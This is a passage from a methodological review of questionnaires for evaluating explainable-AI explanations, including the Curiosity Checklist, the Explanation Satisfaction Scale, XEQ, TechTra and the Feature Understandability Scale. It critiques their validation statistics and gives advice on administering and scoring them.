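The second reason differs from the others because a user who ticks it already has a theory of the system and wants to know whether it is right. Stating that theory and having it corrected may help her more than a new explanation would.

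Suppose the applicant and the loan officer both ask about the refusal. The applicant ticks the fifth reason, about what would have happened if something had been different. The loan officer, who has thirty more applications on her desk, ticks the third, about what the system will do next. He needs the answer about the twenty-year term, preferably with a note that his income is sufficient for the higher monthly payments. That answer won't help her much when the next applicant asks for thirty-five years, so she needs the rule about thirty years. He could work out from the rule that he should ask for a shorter term, but he still wouldn't know whether he could get the loan on his income. If the system gave both of them the same explanation, at least one would have reason to rate it low on satisfaction, and the developers might conclude that it was badly written.

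*Measures for explainable AI* proposes four uses for the answers. The first is this kind of tailoring, in which the system could treat the answers as constraints when it generates an explanation. But the ticks leave much unspecified. The applicant wants to know what would have happened if something had been different, but his tick doesn't show whether he means the term, the amount or his income. To act on it, the system would have to guess or ask him.

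The second use is to show developers which parts of the system need explaining. This seems the most reliable of the four uses because developers need only a rough tally. If most loan officers tick the reason about what the system will do next, developers should work on explaining general rules before they refine explanations of single decisions. The checklist is less reliable for the other two uses, which are detecting explanations that suppress curiosity and measuring the depth of a user's curiosity by the number of ticks.

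### Why more ticks need not mean more curiosity

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a user who ticks more reasons has greater "depth of curiosity", and XAITK's *Curiosity Checklist*, a page in an online collection of tools for explainable AI, repeats the idea. But a tick records only the kind of question a user has, not how much they want the answer. The applicant might tick one box and care deeply about the answer, while a visitor trying out the same system might tick all six with little interest in any of them.

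The reasons also overlap, so a user with one question may tick several. Suppose the applicant only wants to know whether a shorter term would have got him the loan. He can truthfully tick the reason about something being different, the reason about some other decision and, if he didn't expect the refusal, the reason about surprise.

A larger difficulty is that only people who ask for an explanation see the checklist. Suppose a team compares two versions of an interface with 100 users each. With the first version, 80 users ask for an explanation and tick two reasons on average. With the second, only 20 ask, and they tick three on average. Users of the second version seem more curious if the team averages ticks over completed checklists, but less curious if it averages over all 100 users, which gives 1.6 ticks for the first version and 0.6 for the second. At a minimum, a study should report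 how many people could have asked and how many did. It could also give the checklist to a sample of those who didn't ask, with an extra box for not wanting an explanation.

Another problem with the proposal to use depth of curiosity as an *independent variable* is that users determine its value, whereas an experimenter usually sets an independent variable. If users who tick five reasons go on to understand the system better than those who tick one, curiosity may be the cause, but it is equally possible that they already knew more about AI and could think of more to ask.

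### The missing validation study

Hoffman and colleagues report no test of the checklist's reliability or validity in 2018 or in the 2023 revision. XAITK also gives no figures, and it lists only one limitation, that some users will not be curious. No one seems to have properly validated the six reasons yet.

Cronbach's alpha would be the wrong statistic for the checklist. It measures how closely the items correlate, and someone who wonders what the system will do next need not be surprised by what it just did. Test-retest reliability is awkward too, since a good explanation should remove the reason for asking. Researchers could learn more by making a system behave unexpectedly for half the participants and seeing whether that half ticks the reason about surprise more often. They could also give some users an explanation that matches the reason they ticked and others one that doesn't. If the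 matched explanations were no more satisfying, there would be little reason to use the checklist.

Content validity is easier to examine, because the checklist can be compared with Hoffman and colleagues' own table of ten triggers for explanation. Four of the triggers closely match items on the checklist, and a fifth, how the system works, loosely matches one. The other five are the practical ones, and the checklist has no items for them: how to use the system, what it achieves, how much effort it will take, what to do when it gets something wrong, and how to avoid its failures.

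In interviews in 2022, twenty users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, all wanted information that would help them work with the app. Several wanted to know what it could and couldn't do, or how confident it was in a particular identification. None of the checklist's six reasons quite covers these needs. A longer list may not solve the problem either. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the XAI Question Bank, an influential set of questions that users might ask about an AI system, and found that it omitted needs that came up repeatedly as people worked with a system.

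The obvious fix is to add a seventh box for "something else", with space to write. XAITK's page already refers to users' "free responses", although the published checklist has only checkboxes.

The closest thing to a trial of the method is a pilot study by Conati and colleagues, who used a shorter list of their own. They gave nine students a tutoring system with an "explain hint" button beside each hint. Instead of an explanation, the button opened a panel where students chose what they would have liked: why the system gave the hint, how it chose the hint, some other explanation, or none. The students opened the panel for 51% of the hints. Of the 44 responses, 21 were for *why*, 14 for *how*, 6 for no explanation and 3 for something else. Conati and colleagues then built both *why* and *how* explanations, giving priority to *why*. So even a crude list and a few people can help a team decide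 what to build first. The study doesn't show that the answers are precise measurements, since two of the three requests for something else turned out to be complaints about the hints.

### A wish to know, reported as satisfaction

Each statement in the checklist expresses a wish, so a person who agrees with it is saying that she lacks something. An evaluator who treats the statements like those of the satisfaction scale will mistake agreement for satisfaction.

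The *MetaExplainer* system (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) answers users' questions about an AI model's predictions, in this case predictions of diabetes, with several types of explanation in plain English. Twenty university students and researchers who worked with AI tried it. Each received 15 questions with their explanations and also rated statements about the system as a whole. Five of the statements came from the Curiosity Checklist and four from a trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues had published with it.

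Chari and colleagues put the five wishes in Likert format and reported the results as "Percent Satisfied", counting neutral answers as satisfied. "I want to know more about what the AI did" scored highest, at 93.33%. The original statement is about wanting to know what the AI *just did*, and the added "more" makes it even clearer that agreement should not be read as satisfaction, since someone who has read the explanations and wants to know more is hardly reporting that her curiosity is satisfied. The statements about what the AI would have done if something had been different and why it did not make some other decision each scored 86.67%. The statement about what it will do next scored 80%, and the one about surprise scored 66.67%.

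In the text, Chari and colleagues write that over 90% of participants responded positively that the system built their trust and satisfied their curiosity. The figure may come from their separate satisfaction ratings, which also count neutral answers and exceed 90% for all five types of explanation. It can't come from the trust statements, where the highest score is 73.33%. Later in the paper, they take the results to mean that users are curious and eager to use the system, which fits the wording much better.

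The percentages also don't fit twenty people, since each person would count for exactly 5%. They do fit fifteen, since 14 of 15 is 93.33% and 13 of 15 is 86.67%. Perhaps five participants skipped this questionnaire.

This mistake also affects the main result. Chari and colleagues report that 67% of participants were positive about the system overall. That figure, 67.41% in full, is exactly the average of the nine percentages in the list, not the share of participants who were positive overall. The five wishes average 83% and the four trust statements 48%, so leaving out the wishes would lower the overall figure from 67% to 48%.

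To find out whether an explanation satisfied a user's curiosity, a researcher can show the user the reasons they ticked on the checklist and ask which ones the explanation addressed. The researcher could also turn a reason into a statement, such as "The explanation told me why the AI did not make some other decision", and ask whether the user agrees.

### Saying, choosing and taking trouble

Ticks and ratings are still only what people say. Do people who call themselves curious go and find out?

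How strongly people feel a question demands an explanation predicts, to some extent, whether they choose to have it answered. In an early study, Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, showed 72 adults eight everyday questions each, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. The participants rated how strongly each question demanded an explanation, on a seven-point scale, and then chose three to have answered. Each extra point raised the odds of choosing a question by about 20%. (The paper gives the increase as 120%, but its coefficient of 0.18 implies odds 1.2 times as high.) The odds roughly triple from the bottom of the scale to the top.

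A second experiment in the same paper suggests that needing an explanation and being curious are different things. People thought a question demanded an explanation mainly when the answer seemed complex and likely to require an expert. They were more curious when they expected to learn something new or useful. An auditor may well think the refused loan demands an explanation without being curious about it, so researchers who want to measure curiosity should ask about it directly.

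In the 2020 paper's first study, 195 adults rated their curiosity about eight questions and chose three to have answered. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplied the odds of choosing a question by 1.69. For a question with the average 37.5% chance of being chosen (three out of eight), that increase would raise the chance to about 50%.

Liquin and Lombrozo also asked what makes people curious. The strongest predictors were whether people expected the answer to teach them something, whether they thought there was anything to learn from it, and whether it would be useful in future, while surprise mattered less. These results come from questions about pencils and microwave ovens, and may not carry over to AI. But if they do, it is odd that the checklist has a box for surprise and none for usefulness.

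In the same study, participants' ratings of a question's surprise, novelty, usefulness and other qualities together explained 51% of the variation in how curious they said they were, but only 9% of the variation in which answers they chose to see. The comparison is a little unfair to the choices, since everyone had to pick exactly three. Even so, the ratings predicted stated curiosity much better than behaviour, and an evaluator who relied on ratings alone would miss that difference.

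Ticking a box also takes no effort. The Merlin users went through a list of ten categories of question about the app's AI and marked those they were curious about or could already answer. Most, if not all, marked every question. The interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out. Half wouldn't go far out of their way, though some of these would read documentation if it was easy to find. Those willing to do more were mainly people who built AI systems for a living or were unusually keen on birds. If these users had filled in the Curiosity Checklist, nearly all might have ticked nearly every box, and their answers wouldn't have distinguished mild interest from a willingness to track down the developers.

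Three of the users became more curious during the interview. Asking people what they are curious about can make them more curious, which is another reason to keep the checklist short and to record users' requests before showing it to them.

Behavioural indicators get closer to strength of curiosity because they require some time or effort from the user. A researcher can count requests for explanations, log which pages people open and how long they spend on them, or count follow-up questions. She can also make users wait for an explanation. If the applicant will sit through a thirty-second delay and the idle visitor leaves after five, the applicant is probably more curious, even if both ticked the same six boxes. Conati and colleagues also tracked students' eyes in their main study, which helps because a page can be open without anyone reading it.

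Behaviour is also ambiguous, however, because people click for reasons other than curiosity. In the tutoring pilot, six of the 44 responses came from students who opened the panel only to say that they wanted no explanation, probably because they knew that the researchers were collecting feedback. People may also ask because they feel unsure of themselves. Cau and Spano found that people who requested help were less confident. They suggest that seeking AI support may undermine confidence, but low confidence could just as well lead people to seek support.

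A user who doesn't ask for an explanation isn't necessarily uninterested. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these looked purely financial or left out demographics, so they seem to have guessed what they would learn and preferred not to know. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have improved their decisions, so users can also fail to ask for explanations that would help them.

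It is therefore best to collect users' checklist answers along with a log of their behaviour, since developers need both to know which explanations users open and why. The log shows that the loan officer opened the explanation for nine out of ten refusals and none of the approvals, and the items she ticked show that she was trying to predict the next decision.

### When an explanation stops the questions

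The explanation itself can also be the reason for a low number of requests. Besides too much detail and too little chance to ask, *Measures for explainable AI* describes two other ways explanations can suppress curiosity. They can make people feel ignorant, and therefore reluctant to ask, as a letter that told the applicant about "regularised coefficients" might. They can also leave so many questions open that people become confused and lose interest, as might happen if the letter mentioned six interacting factors and settled none of them.

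Hoffman and colleagues hope the checklist will help reveal when explanations suppress curiosity, but users see it only when they ask for an explanation, and those whose curiosity has been suppressed don't ask. A researcher can look for indirect signs, such as users who stop asking after the first few explanations. Satisfied users stop asking too, so she also needs other evidence, such as whether these users can predict what the system will do. If they predict badly, they have probably either given up or wrongly concluded that they understand the system.

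It also helps to make asking easy. In their main study, Conati and colleagues left some of the system's workings out of the explanations to avoid overwhelming the students, and put a button on every page labelled "I would have liked to know more". Students could press it without composing a question or revealing what they didn't know. Users may press such a button because the explanation taught them enough to have a further question. For example, an applicant who learns that the term was too long may then want to know the limit.

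## Choosing among the later questionnaires

With the satisfaction scale, users rate a single explanation. But the man whom the lender refused might question a chatbot about the refusal for ten minutes, use the lender's app for a year, or get stuck on one word in the list of factors. Researchers published at least eight further questionnaires between 2020 and 2026, and the first thing to find out about each is whether people use it to rate an explanation, a whole interaction, the system, or one input to the system. If a team redesigns its chatbot and then has users rate one message, the score may not change even if the conversations have improved a lot.

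### Rating a whole conversation

The XEQ Scale (short for XAI Experience Quality) is for explanations given by a chatbot. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a rejected credit application. The applicant asks why the lender rejected him, what else would help, how it calculated his risk score, and what someone in a similar position did to get approved. Each answer could be adequate by itself even if the conversation made no progress. The paper defines the quality of an experience as the extent to which it satisfies a person's explanation needs.

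The team started with 40 items. They took 23 from instruments by Hoffman and colleagues (seven from the Goodness Checklist, eight from the satisfaction scale and eight from a trust scale) and ten from the System Causability Scale, and wrote seven new ones about interaction. Merging the duplicates left 32. Thirteen XAI experts, ten from universities and three from industry, then looked at three sample experiences and rated each item's relevance. The team kept the 18 items that at least ten experts rated somewhat or extremely relevant.

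The usual standard would have required eleven of the 13 experts to find an item relevant, and four of the 18 items fall short of it. The set also misses both of the paper's own targets. On average, 88% of the experts found an item relevant (the target was 90%), and all 13 agreed on the relevance of only four items, or 22% (the target was 80%). Wijekoon and colleagues went ahead because the average was close to its target, which seems reasonable for a draft.

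Oddly, the selection removed all the items on whether people could request more detail, adjust the level of detail and express all their needs. The final scale has four dimensions, named learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. The three engagement items are about whether the explanations were consistent, whether they arrived promptly and whether the experience progressed sensibly. Our applicant could agree with all three even if the chatbot never let him ask a follow-up question. A team whose main improvement is allowing follow-up questions should add an item about them and report it separately.

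Another item needs care because users rate whether the information showed them that the AI system performs *well*. If a chatbot correctly tells the applicant that the system makes many mistakes on forty-year loans, he should disagree with the item, which lowers the chatbot's score even though its answer was accurate.

In the main test, 238 people each rated one of two systems. Students rated a chatbot that recommends courses, and people in social or low-rent housing rated a system for welfare applications. Each person saw either a fairly good interaction or a deliberately poor one. The poor one had less variety, answers that did not fit the question or the user's knowledge, and little encouragement to continue.

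The scale's main weakness is probably that it is meant for interactive explanations but was tested with participants who did not interact with any. They watched a video and imagined themselves as the user. They did not question the chatbot or have a task to finish, although one item is about whether the experience helped to complete the task.

The results were otherwise encouraging. Alpha was 0.956, partly because the scale is long. That figure implies a mean correlation between items of about 0.55, and eight items with the same mean correlation would have reached 0.91. Good experiences averaged 71 out of 90 and poor ones 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

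The paper reports a Cohen's *d* of 1.76 for the difference between the two versions, but its other figures suggest about 0.8. The lower value fits both the *p*-value of the paper's *t*-test and the result of a second test, in which a simple classifier used a person's 18 answers to predict which version they had seen. The classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If *d* were 1.76, a single cut-off on the total score should be right about 81% of the time. A *d* of 0.8 is still large by the usual conventions, but a researcher who plans a study around 1.76 will recruit far too few people.

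Someone who gives the neutral answer to every item scores 54, and the average was slightly above that even for the version that the researchers had made bad on purpose. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that an experience was good.

The evidence for the four dimensions is much weaker than for the total. The exploratory analysis found one dominant factor, and all 18 items load on it at 0.59 or more. Wijekoon and colleagues then tested the four dimensions, to which they had assigned the items by consensus, and took loadings above 0.5 as confirmation. They don't report how well the four-dimension model fits or compare it with a one-dimension model. Eight of the 18 loadings from this test are above 1, and the highest is 1.16. When each item belongs to one factor, a standardised loading is a correlation, so it can't exceed 1. Either the loadings are unstandardised, in which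 case the threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean much, or something went wrong in the estimation.

This matters because Wijekoon and colleagues suggest using the dimension scores to decide what to fix. In their example, the manager of a motor insurer finds a low utility score among her sales staff and adds another kind of explanation. On present evidence, she would do better to look at the answers to individual items, which she also does in the example, and treat only the total as a score.

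The items that the fewest experts rated as relevant had the highest average correlation with the total score. The average was 0.81 for the four items that only ten of the 13 experts rated as relevant, compared with 0.71 for the four that all 13 did. The first group includes "The experience was satisfying" and the item with the highest correlation of all, on whether the experience answered all of the person's explanation needs. Three experts did not rate that item as relevant, although it is practically the definition of what the scale measures. Perhaps the experts preferred specific questions, while the participants answered mostly from a general impression.

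Finally, 35 of the students rated their experience again four weeks later, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between repeated scores, of 0.86, but that value matches the reliability of the average of two ratings (twice 0.756, divided by 1.756). Most studies have people fill in a questionnaire only once, so 0.76 is the relevant figure for them. It is acceptable for comparing groups but rather low for drawing conclusions about one person.

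### Rating the explanation itself

The System Causability Scale, which supplied ten of the items above, is older and simpler. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller published it in 2020 and modelled it on the System Usability Scale, which its author called "quick and dirty". Both scales have ten items. People use the System Causability Scale to rate an explanation, or the interface that delivers it, on five grades of agreement. The items cover practical matters such as whether the user could change the level of detail, needed outside help, noticed inconsistencies or got the explanations in time.

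"Causability" suggests something more specific, and Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (2026), describe the scale as focused on users' understanding of causes. But the parts that later researchers have borrowed are mostly about convenience. None of the 32 items that Wijekoon and colleagues presented to their experts mentions causes.

According to Wijekoon and colleagues, the scale has been tested only in one small pilot study in medicine. The good reputation of the usability scale doesn't extend to it, because the items have new wording and a new subject. One item is also hard to interpret because it is about whether *most people* would learn to understand the explanations quickly. A loan officer who found them easy but thinks most people would struggle should disagree with it. The scale is useful for a quick check during design but is a poor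 choice for the main result of a study.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a questionnaire for people with no training in AI. Their 30 items, each rated on a seven-point agreement scale, combine questions from Hoffman, Holzinger and the usability scale with new ones, including negated versions of existing questions. The items cover transparency, usability and *simulatability* (roughly, whether the user could reproduce the system's reasoning). The researchers tested the questionnaire on 286 people from an online labour platform, who answered everyday multiple-choice questions, such as which season suits a hiker with pollen allergies, with advice from a virtual agent. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 questions in the main task. Participants saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none.

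Totals on the full questionnaire can run from 30 to 210, with 120 as neutral. Explanations that described what would have changed the agent's answer scored highest, at 177, and tables of probabilities scored lowest, at 145. People who received no explanations still rated items such as "The explanations were useful", and they averaged 158, higher than people who received the probability tables. Perhaps they took the agent's advice for an explanation, or perhaps they were rating the agent. A researcher who tested only decision trees, which averaged 164, might have been pleased with that score without knowing that people who received no explanations scored only six points lower.

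Scores on the questionnaire correlated with trust at 0.56 and with the number of correct answers at only 0.15. Silva and colleagues treat the correlation with trust as support for the questionnaire's validity, but it could equally have arisen because people who liked the agent rated it highly on everything.

Silva and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, dropped the items with low loadings, and kept 14 items in three groups, which they interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability (alphas of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81). The first group consists of the only five negatively worded items left in the questionnaire, such as "I had trouble using the explanations to answer the question". Items worded in the same direction often correlate because some people agree with everything and others miss a "not". So the first factor may reflect the wording rather than transparency, especially since its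 items are mostly about using the explanations.

Silva and colleagues checked the alphas by recalculating them on random thirds of the same data. This shows that the figures don't depend on a few unusual people, but it can't replace a new sample. The researchers say that the short form still needs validation. It also seems less sensitive, since seven differences between conditions were statistically significant with 30 items and only one was with 14.

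Vilone and Longo's *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) presents a questionnaire for comparing the explanations that different XAI methods produce. They tried a first version in a pilot study, revised it, and examined the revised version with exploratory factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, 2025) count twelve items in the questionnaire. One is about whether the person needed a book, an internet search or someone else's help to understand the method.

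Unusually, Vilone and Longo also compared people's answers with quantitative metrics of the explanations. This is useful because it checks the ratings against something other than more ratings. But an explanation can score well on a metric even if people can't follow it. If an explanation reproduces the lender's model perfectly in 400 rules, the applicant would be right to rate it low. Vilone and Longo call their questionnaire valid and reliable, but only "promising". The obvious next step would be a confirmatory test on new people and new explanations.

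### Rating the system

Silva's result points to a general difficulty. Many studies compare a system with and without explanations, and people in the second group have no explanations to rate. One way around this is to have everyone rate the system instead of the explanations.

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness Scale has six items. It adapts an idea from research on pilots and other operators, who need to perceive what is going on, understand it and predict what comes next. Two items cover whether users can tell what information the system collects, two cover whether they understand what the system does with that information, and two cover whether they can foresee the result. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness*, gave it to 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 users of Spotify's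 song recommendations. Alpha was 0.93 and 0.91, respectively, which is high for so few items.

The other evidence is mixed. Scores correlated with trust at 0.53 among users of the contact-tracing app and at 0.30 among Spotify users. They correlated with usefulness in the first study but not significantly in the second. Neither study changed the system, so neither could show whether scores rise when a system becomes easier to follow, which is the main thing a developer would want to know.

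Schrills and colleagues also wrote a version in plain language, and the Spotify users filled in both. People took about 40 seconds over each and liked them about equally. But the two versions correlated at only 0.52. They have the same structure and the same purpose, the same people answered them in one sitting, and each has an alpha of about 0.9, so one would expect a much higher figure. The plain version correlated more strongly with a different questionnaire, on how transparent a recommender system seems to its users (0.73), than with the original scale. Schrills and colleagues suspect that sentences beginning with "I" made people think about themselves more than about the system. Whatever the cause, this is a striking case of how much a well-meant rewording can change. They advise researchers to adapt the instructions to the system and leave the items alone. (The paper prints identical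 English items for both versions, so anyone who wants the original should check the wording against the group's earlier publications.)

Predictability has also had its own questionnaire, the Perceived System Predictability scale, since 2026. It is worth considering if a team mainly wants to know whether users feel able to predict what the system will do, since two items from a broader scale provide limited evidence of that.

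Ratings on the TechTra Scales are even less tied to any particular explanation. Hein and colleagues designed the scales for all kinds of technology, so a team can use them before it has written any explanations. The two scales have ten matching items and seven grades of agreement. On the first, people rate how transparent various things *seem*, such as how the product works, why it behaves as it does, what personal data it uses and what it will do next. On the second, they rate how transparent the same things *should be*.

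The second scale measures how much people need to know something, which the other questionnaires don't measure. Suppose the loan officer gives the system two out of seven for showing how it works. If she also gives a two for how much she needs to know this, the developers can leave it alone, but if she gives a seven, they should improve it. The second scale also complements the Curiosity Checklist, because it records how much people want to know something and doesn't require them to request an explanation first.

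In the first study, 191 people rated a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. The chatbot seemed least transparent, and people also wanted the most transparency from it. Perceived transparency and the need for transparency did not correlate (−0.09), so asking about both is worth the extra minute. The need scale correlated at 0.63 with an older questionnaire on the demand for explanations, about as one would hope. In a second study, 23 professionals who design and test products found both scales easy to use. Nine of them wanted to learn more about the reasons behind the answers, so the team added open questions. In a third study, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot that either did or didn't explain how it guessed their age and recognised plants. Hein and colleagues conclude that the scales are sensitive to such differences.

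The main weakness is in how Hein and colleagues chose the ten items from 21. Across the three products, the gap between need and perception was widest for personal data (average need 5.0, average perception 3.4). The next two widest gaps were for what to do when an error occurs and what error messages mean. Hein and colleagues dropped both error items because they correlated less well with the rest, "error" means different things for different products, and people who have never seen an error can't say much about one. The final scales therefore leave out something people evidently wanted to know. The Curiosity Checklist also omits errors. Selecting items by how well they correlate with each other tends to remove a need that is unlike the others, so a team building a system whose errors matter should ask about them in a separate item.

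### Rating one input

An explanation can also fail because one word in it is unclear. If the lender writes that the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low, he understands the first but has to guess what the second means. The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well people understand a single *feature*, which is an input to the model, such as income. Developers can use it before they train a model, to favour inputs that people will understand when an explanation mentions them.

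Rossberg and colleagues developed their questionnaire more thoroughly than anyone else in this group. They took a draft to six experts and then to two small groups of laypeople, had 89 people comment on the wording, and recruited 1,440 for the main study. Each participant in the main study rated three of nine features from medicine, hiring and lending, including credit score, debt and cancer stage. The researchers used half of these participants to find the factor structure and the other half to test it. The questionnaire has an eight-item version for numerical features and a nine-item version for categorical ones. Both have two factors, one for understanding the feature and how it is measured, and one for its relation to the outcome.

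The two-factor model fits well, with a comparative fit index of 0.99 for both versions, where 1 is perfect. A one-factor model does clearly worse. For the numerical version, a second index is 0.092, slightly over the usual limit of 0.08, which Rossberg and colleagues attribute to the small size of the model. Reliability is between 0.84 and 0.92. Because three ratings from the same person are not independent, they repeated the analysis 500 times with one rating per person and got nearly the same structure.

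The second factor may not measure understanding, however. Its three items cover whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important, and whether it is fair that it influences the outcome. Our applicant understands what "gender" and "marital status" mean, and he may also see why a lender would find them informative. But if he thinks it wrong to use them, he will give them low ratings on all three items, and the scale will record both features as hard to understand. Rossberg and colleagues rightly rejected a focus group member's suggestion to ask about fairness, because fairness has nothing to do with understanding, yet both versions of the scale include the fairness item.

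A team can avoid the problem by scoring the two factors separately. The first factor is a good measure of how well people *think* they understand a feature, but nobody has yet shown that it matches what they know. Rossberg and colleagues list the reliance on self-report and the lack of a retest among the limitations.

### A new questionnaire or a shared one

Researchers are tempted to write their own scale or mix items from several because the many available scales are imperfect. There are decent reasons to do so. The existing items may not fit a radiologist's work, or what needs rating may be new, as it was for Rossberg and colleagues. Using different scales also keeps the flaws of one scale from affecting everyone's results.

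The case against writing a new questionnaire is stronger for most studies. Hein and colleagues, who reviewed the existing scales, object that questionnaires made for one study usually lack thorough testing and fit only the product they were made for. A team with 60 participants can't both test a new scale and rely on it. Rossberg and colleagues needed more than 1,500 people, and their scale still isn't finished.

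The new scales are also less independent than they look. Most of the XEQ item pool came from Hoffman and Holzinger, and Silva and colleagues drew on the same two sources. Rossberg and colleagues adapted items from Holzinger and from Vilone and Longo, while Hein and colleagues took inspiration from Hoffman, Silva and Wijekoon, among others. A new scale can therefore have the same gaps as the old ones while producing scores that can't be compared with theirs.

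An imperfect scale does only modest harm if its fault is random error. Measurement error shrinks a difference between groups in proportion to the square root of the reliability, so a real difference of half a standard deviation appears as 0.49 with a reliability of 0.95 and as 0.43 with a reliability of 0.75. A team using the less reliable scale needs about 27% more participants to make up for this, which is inconvenient but takes less work than building a new scale. Extra participants don't help if the scale measures the wrong thing. A team that cares about follow-up questions or error messages can't learn about them from a scale that omits them.

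The sensible compromise is to use one existing scale word for word, so that others can compare and combine studies, and to add a few questions about what is special about the system, with their results reported separately. Scores on the shared scale still need caution, because a 3.9 from students who watched a video and a 3.6 from applicants who were denied a loan are not directly comparable. Differences within studies, such as the gain from a new kind of explanation over the old one, are easier to compare across studies than averages are. Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ scores for more than 100 real systems and grade new systems against them, with "excellent" for the top tenth. That would make a single score much easier to interpret, provided the people who rate the systems are reasonably similar.

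The table takes the evaluator's question as the starting point. "Moderate" means evidence from a reasonably large sample with an important gap.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Instrument | What people rate | How strong the validation is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users feel that this explanation was enough? | Explanation Satisfaction Scale, 8 items | One explanation | Weak: very small original tests, although later studies allow some comparison |
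| Did the whole conversation meet the user's needs? | XEQ Scale, 18 items | A whole interaction | Moderate for the total score, weak for the four dimensions |
| Is there an obvious problem with our explanation interface? | System Causability Scale, 10 items | An explanation or its interface | Weak: one small medical pilot |
| Which kind of explanation can untrained people follow and apply? | Silva and colleagues' survey, 30 items | The explanations from one agent | Moderate for the 30 items, weak for the 14-item form |
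| Which XAI method gives better explanations? | Vilone and Longo's questionnaire, 12 items | Explanations from an XAI method | Promising: factor analysis, alpha and a comparison with metrics, but no confirmatory test |
| Do users feel that they can follow what the system does with information? | Subjective Information Processing Awareness Scale, 6 items | The system | Moderate: consistent in two samples, but no experiment |
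| What do users want to know, and how much of it seems clear already? | TechTra Scales, two sets of 10 items | Any technology | Moderate: three studies, but nothing on errors |
| Which inputs will people understand when an explanation mentions them? | Feature Understandability Scale, 8 or 9 items | One input | Strong for the two-factor structure, untested against what people actually know |
| Why did this user ask for an explanation? | Curiosity Checklist, 6 reasons | The user's own reasons | None yet |

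## Administering and scoring the questionnaires

Hoffman and colleagues have published two versions of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, so a team that wants to use it word for word has to choose one. The 2018 version has eight items, and the 2023 revision, in *Measures for explainable AI*, has seven. The revision drops the item on when to trust the system and changes "understand" to "know" in the first item, which is about how the system works. The 2023 article doesn't explain either change, so they may be deliberate or mistakes.

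### Fixing the version

Later researchers have added variations of their own.

| Source | Items | First item | Trust item | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2018 | 8 | I understand | When to trust and not trust the system | 5 (agree strongly) to 1 (disagree strongly) |
| *Measures for explainable AI* | 7 | I know | None | 1 to 5, with the labels listed from agreement to disagreement |
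| *Explaining AI Without Code* | 8 | I understand | When to trust and not trust the model | Five steps, strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* | 8, in German | I know | How trustworthy the system is | Five steps, completely agree to completely disagree |
| Sunny | 7 | I know | None | 1 to 5 in the main text, 1 to 7 in the appendix |

These differences can change the results. A loan officer who answers 4 to every item except the trust item, which she gives a 2, averages 3.75 on the eight-item form but 4 on the seven-item form, which omits the trust item. Her opinion is the same in both cases. Totals are even harder to compare, since a total of 28 is an average of 4 on seven items but 3.5 on eight.

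The wording of the trust item matters too. In the original, users rate whether the explanation lets them judge *when* to trust the system. In the German study, they rate whether the explanation "lets me know how trustworthy the learner is", which is nearly the wording of the Goodness Checklist for independent judges. If the lender tells its officers only that the system is right 90% of the time, they know how trustworthy it is overall but can't tell which recommendations to doubt, so they could truthfully agree with the German study's item and disagree with the original.

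The scores in Sunny's study are hard to interpret because the answer format is unclear. The best explanations averaged 4.15, which is high on a five-point scale, the format given in the main text, but barely above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Sunny also credits the items to COP-12, a framework of properties that good explanations should have, although they match the seven items of Hoffman's 2023 scale word for word. Anyone collecting studies that used Hoffman's scale will probably miss this one.

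Even the direction of the scale can get lost. A literal reader of the 2023 article would give strong agreement a 1, whereas the 2018 form gives it a 5. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* reports a difference in satisfaction of 0.109 between people who saw a visual explanation and people who saw only accuracy figures. It gives no group means for satisfaction, and elsewhere in the study low numbers stand for agreement, so it is hard to tell which group was more satisfied. (The difference was small enough to be chance, so little hangs on it here.)

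The 2018 form is the better default because a team can't add the trust item after the study, but can leave it out of the scores to compare them with seven-item studies. The wording will still differ, since one form uses "understand" where the other uses "know", and nobody seems to have tested how much that matters.

The details others need to compare the scores fit on half a page of an appendix. A paper needs to include the items exactly as users saw them, without translation, and the publication they came from. It also needs to give the answer labels with their numbers, when in the study people answered, and the mean and standard deviation of each item and of the whole scale.

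### What people are rating

The published items contain a placeholder, "[software, algorithm, tool]", which researchers replace with the name of whatever they are explaining. *Explaining AI Without Code* uses "the trained model", which suits people who have just trained one. A loan applicant may not know that a model was involved, so "the lender's automated system" would be better. The name should match what users see on the screen and stay the same in every item and every group. Sunny's appendix leaves the placeholder unfilled, so readers can't tell what the participants were rating.

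Even with the brackets filled in, most of the items are about how the system works, while many explanations cover one decision. Our applicant may learn all he wanted to know from a letter that gives the forty-year term as the reason for the refusal, and still disagree that he understands how the system works. A team that evaluates such letters could change "how the system works" to "why the system refused my application". That seems a good change, but the team's paper should then describe the scale as adapted.

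Changing the object of a questionnaire can also produce statements that make no sense. The German study replaced "system" with "explanation" in a questionnaire about trust in automation, so participants had to rate statements such as "The actions of the explanation can have negative consequences." Explanations don't act, so participants had to guess what the researchers meant.

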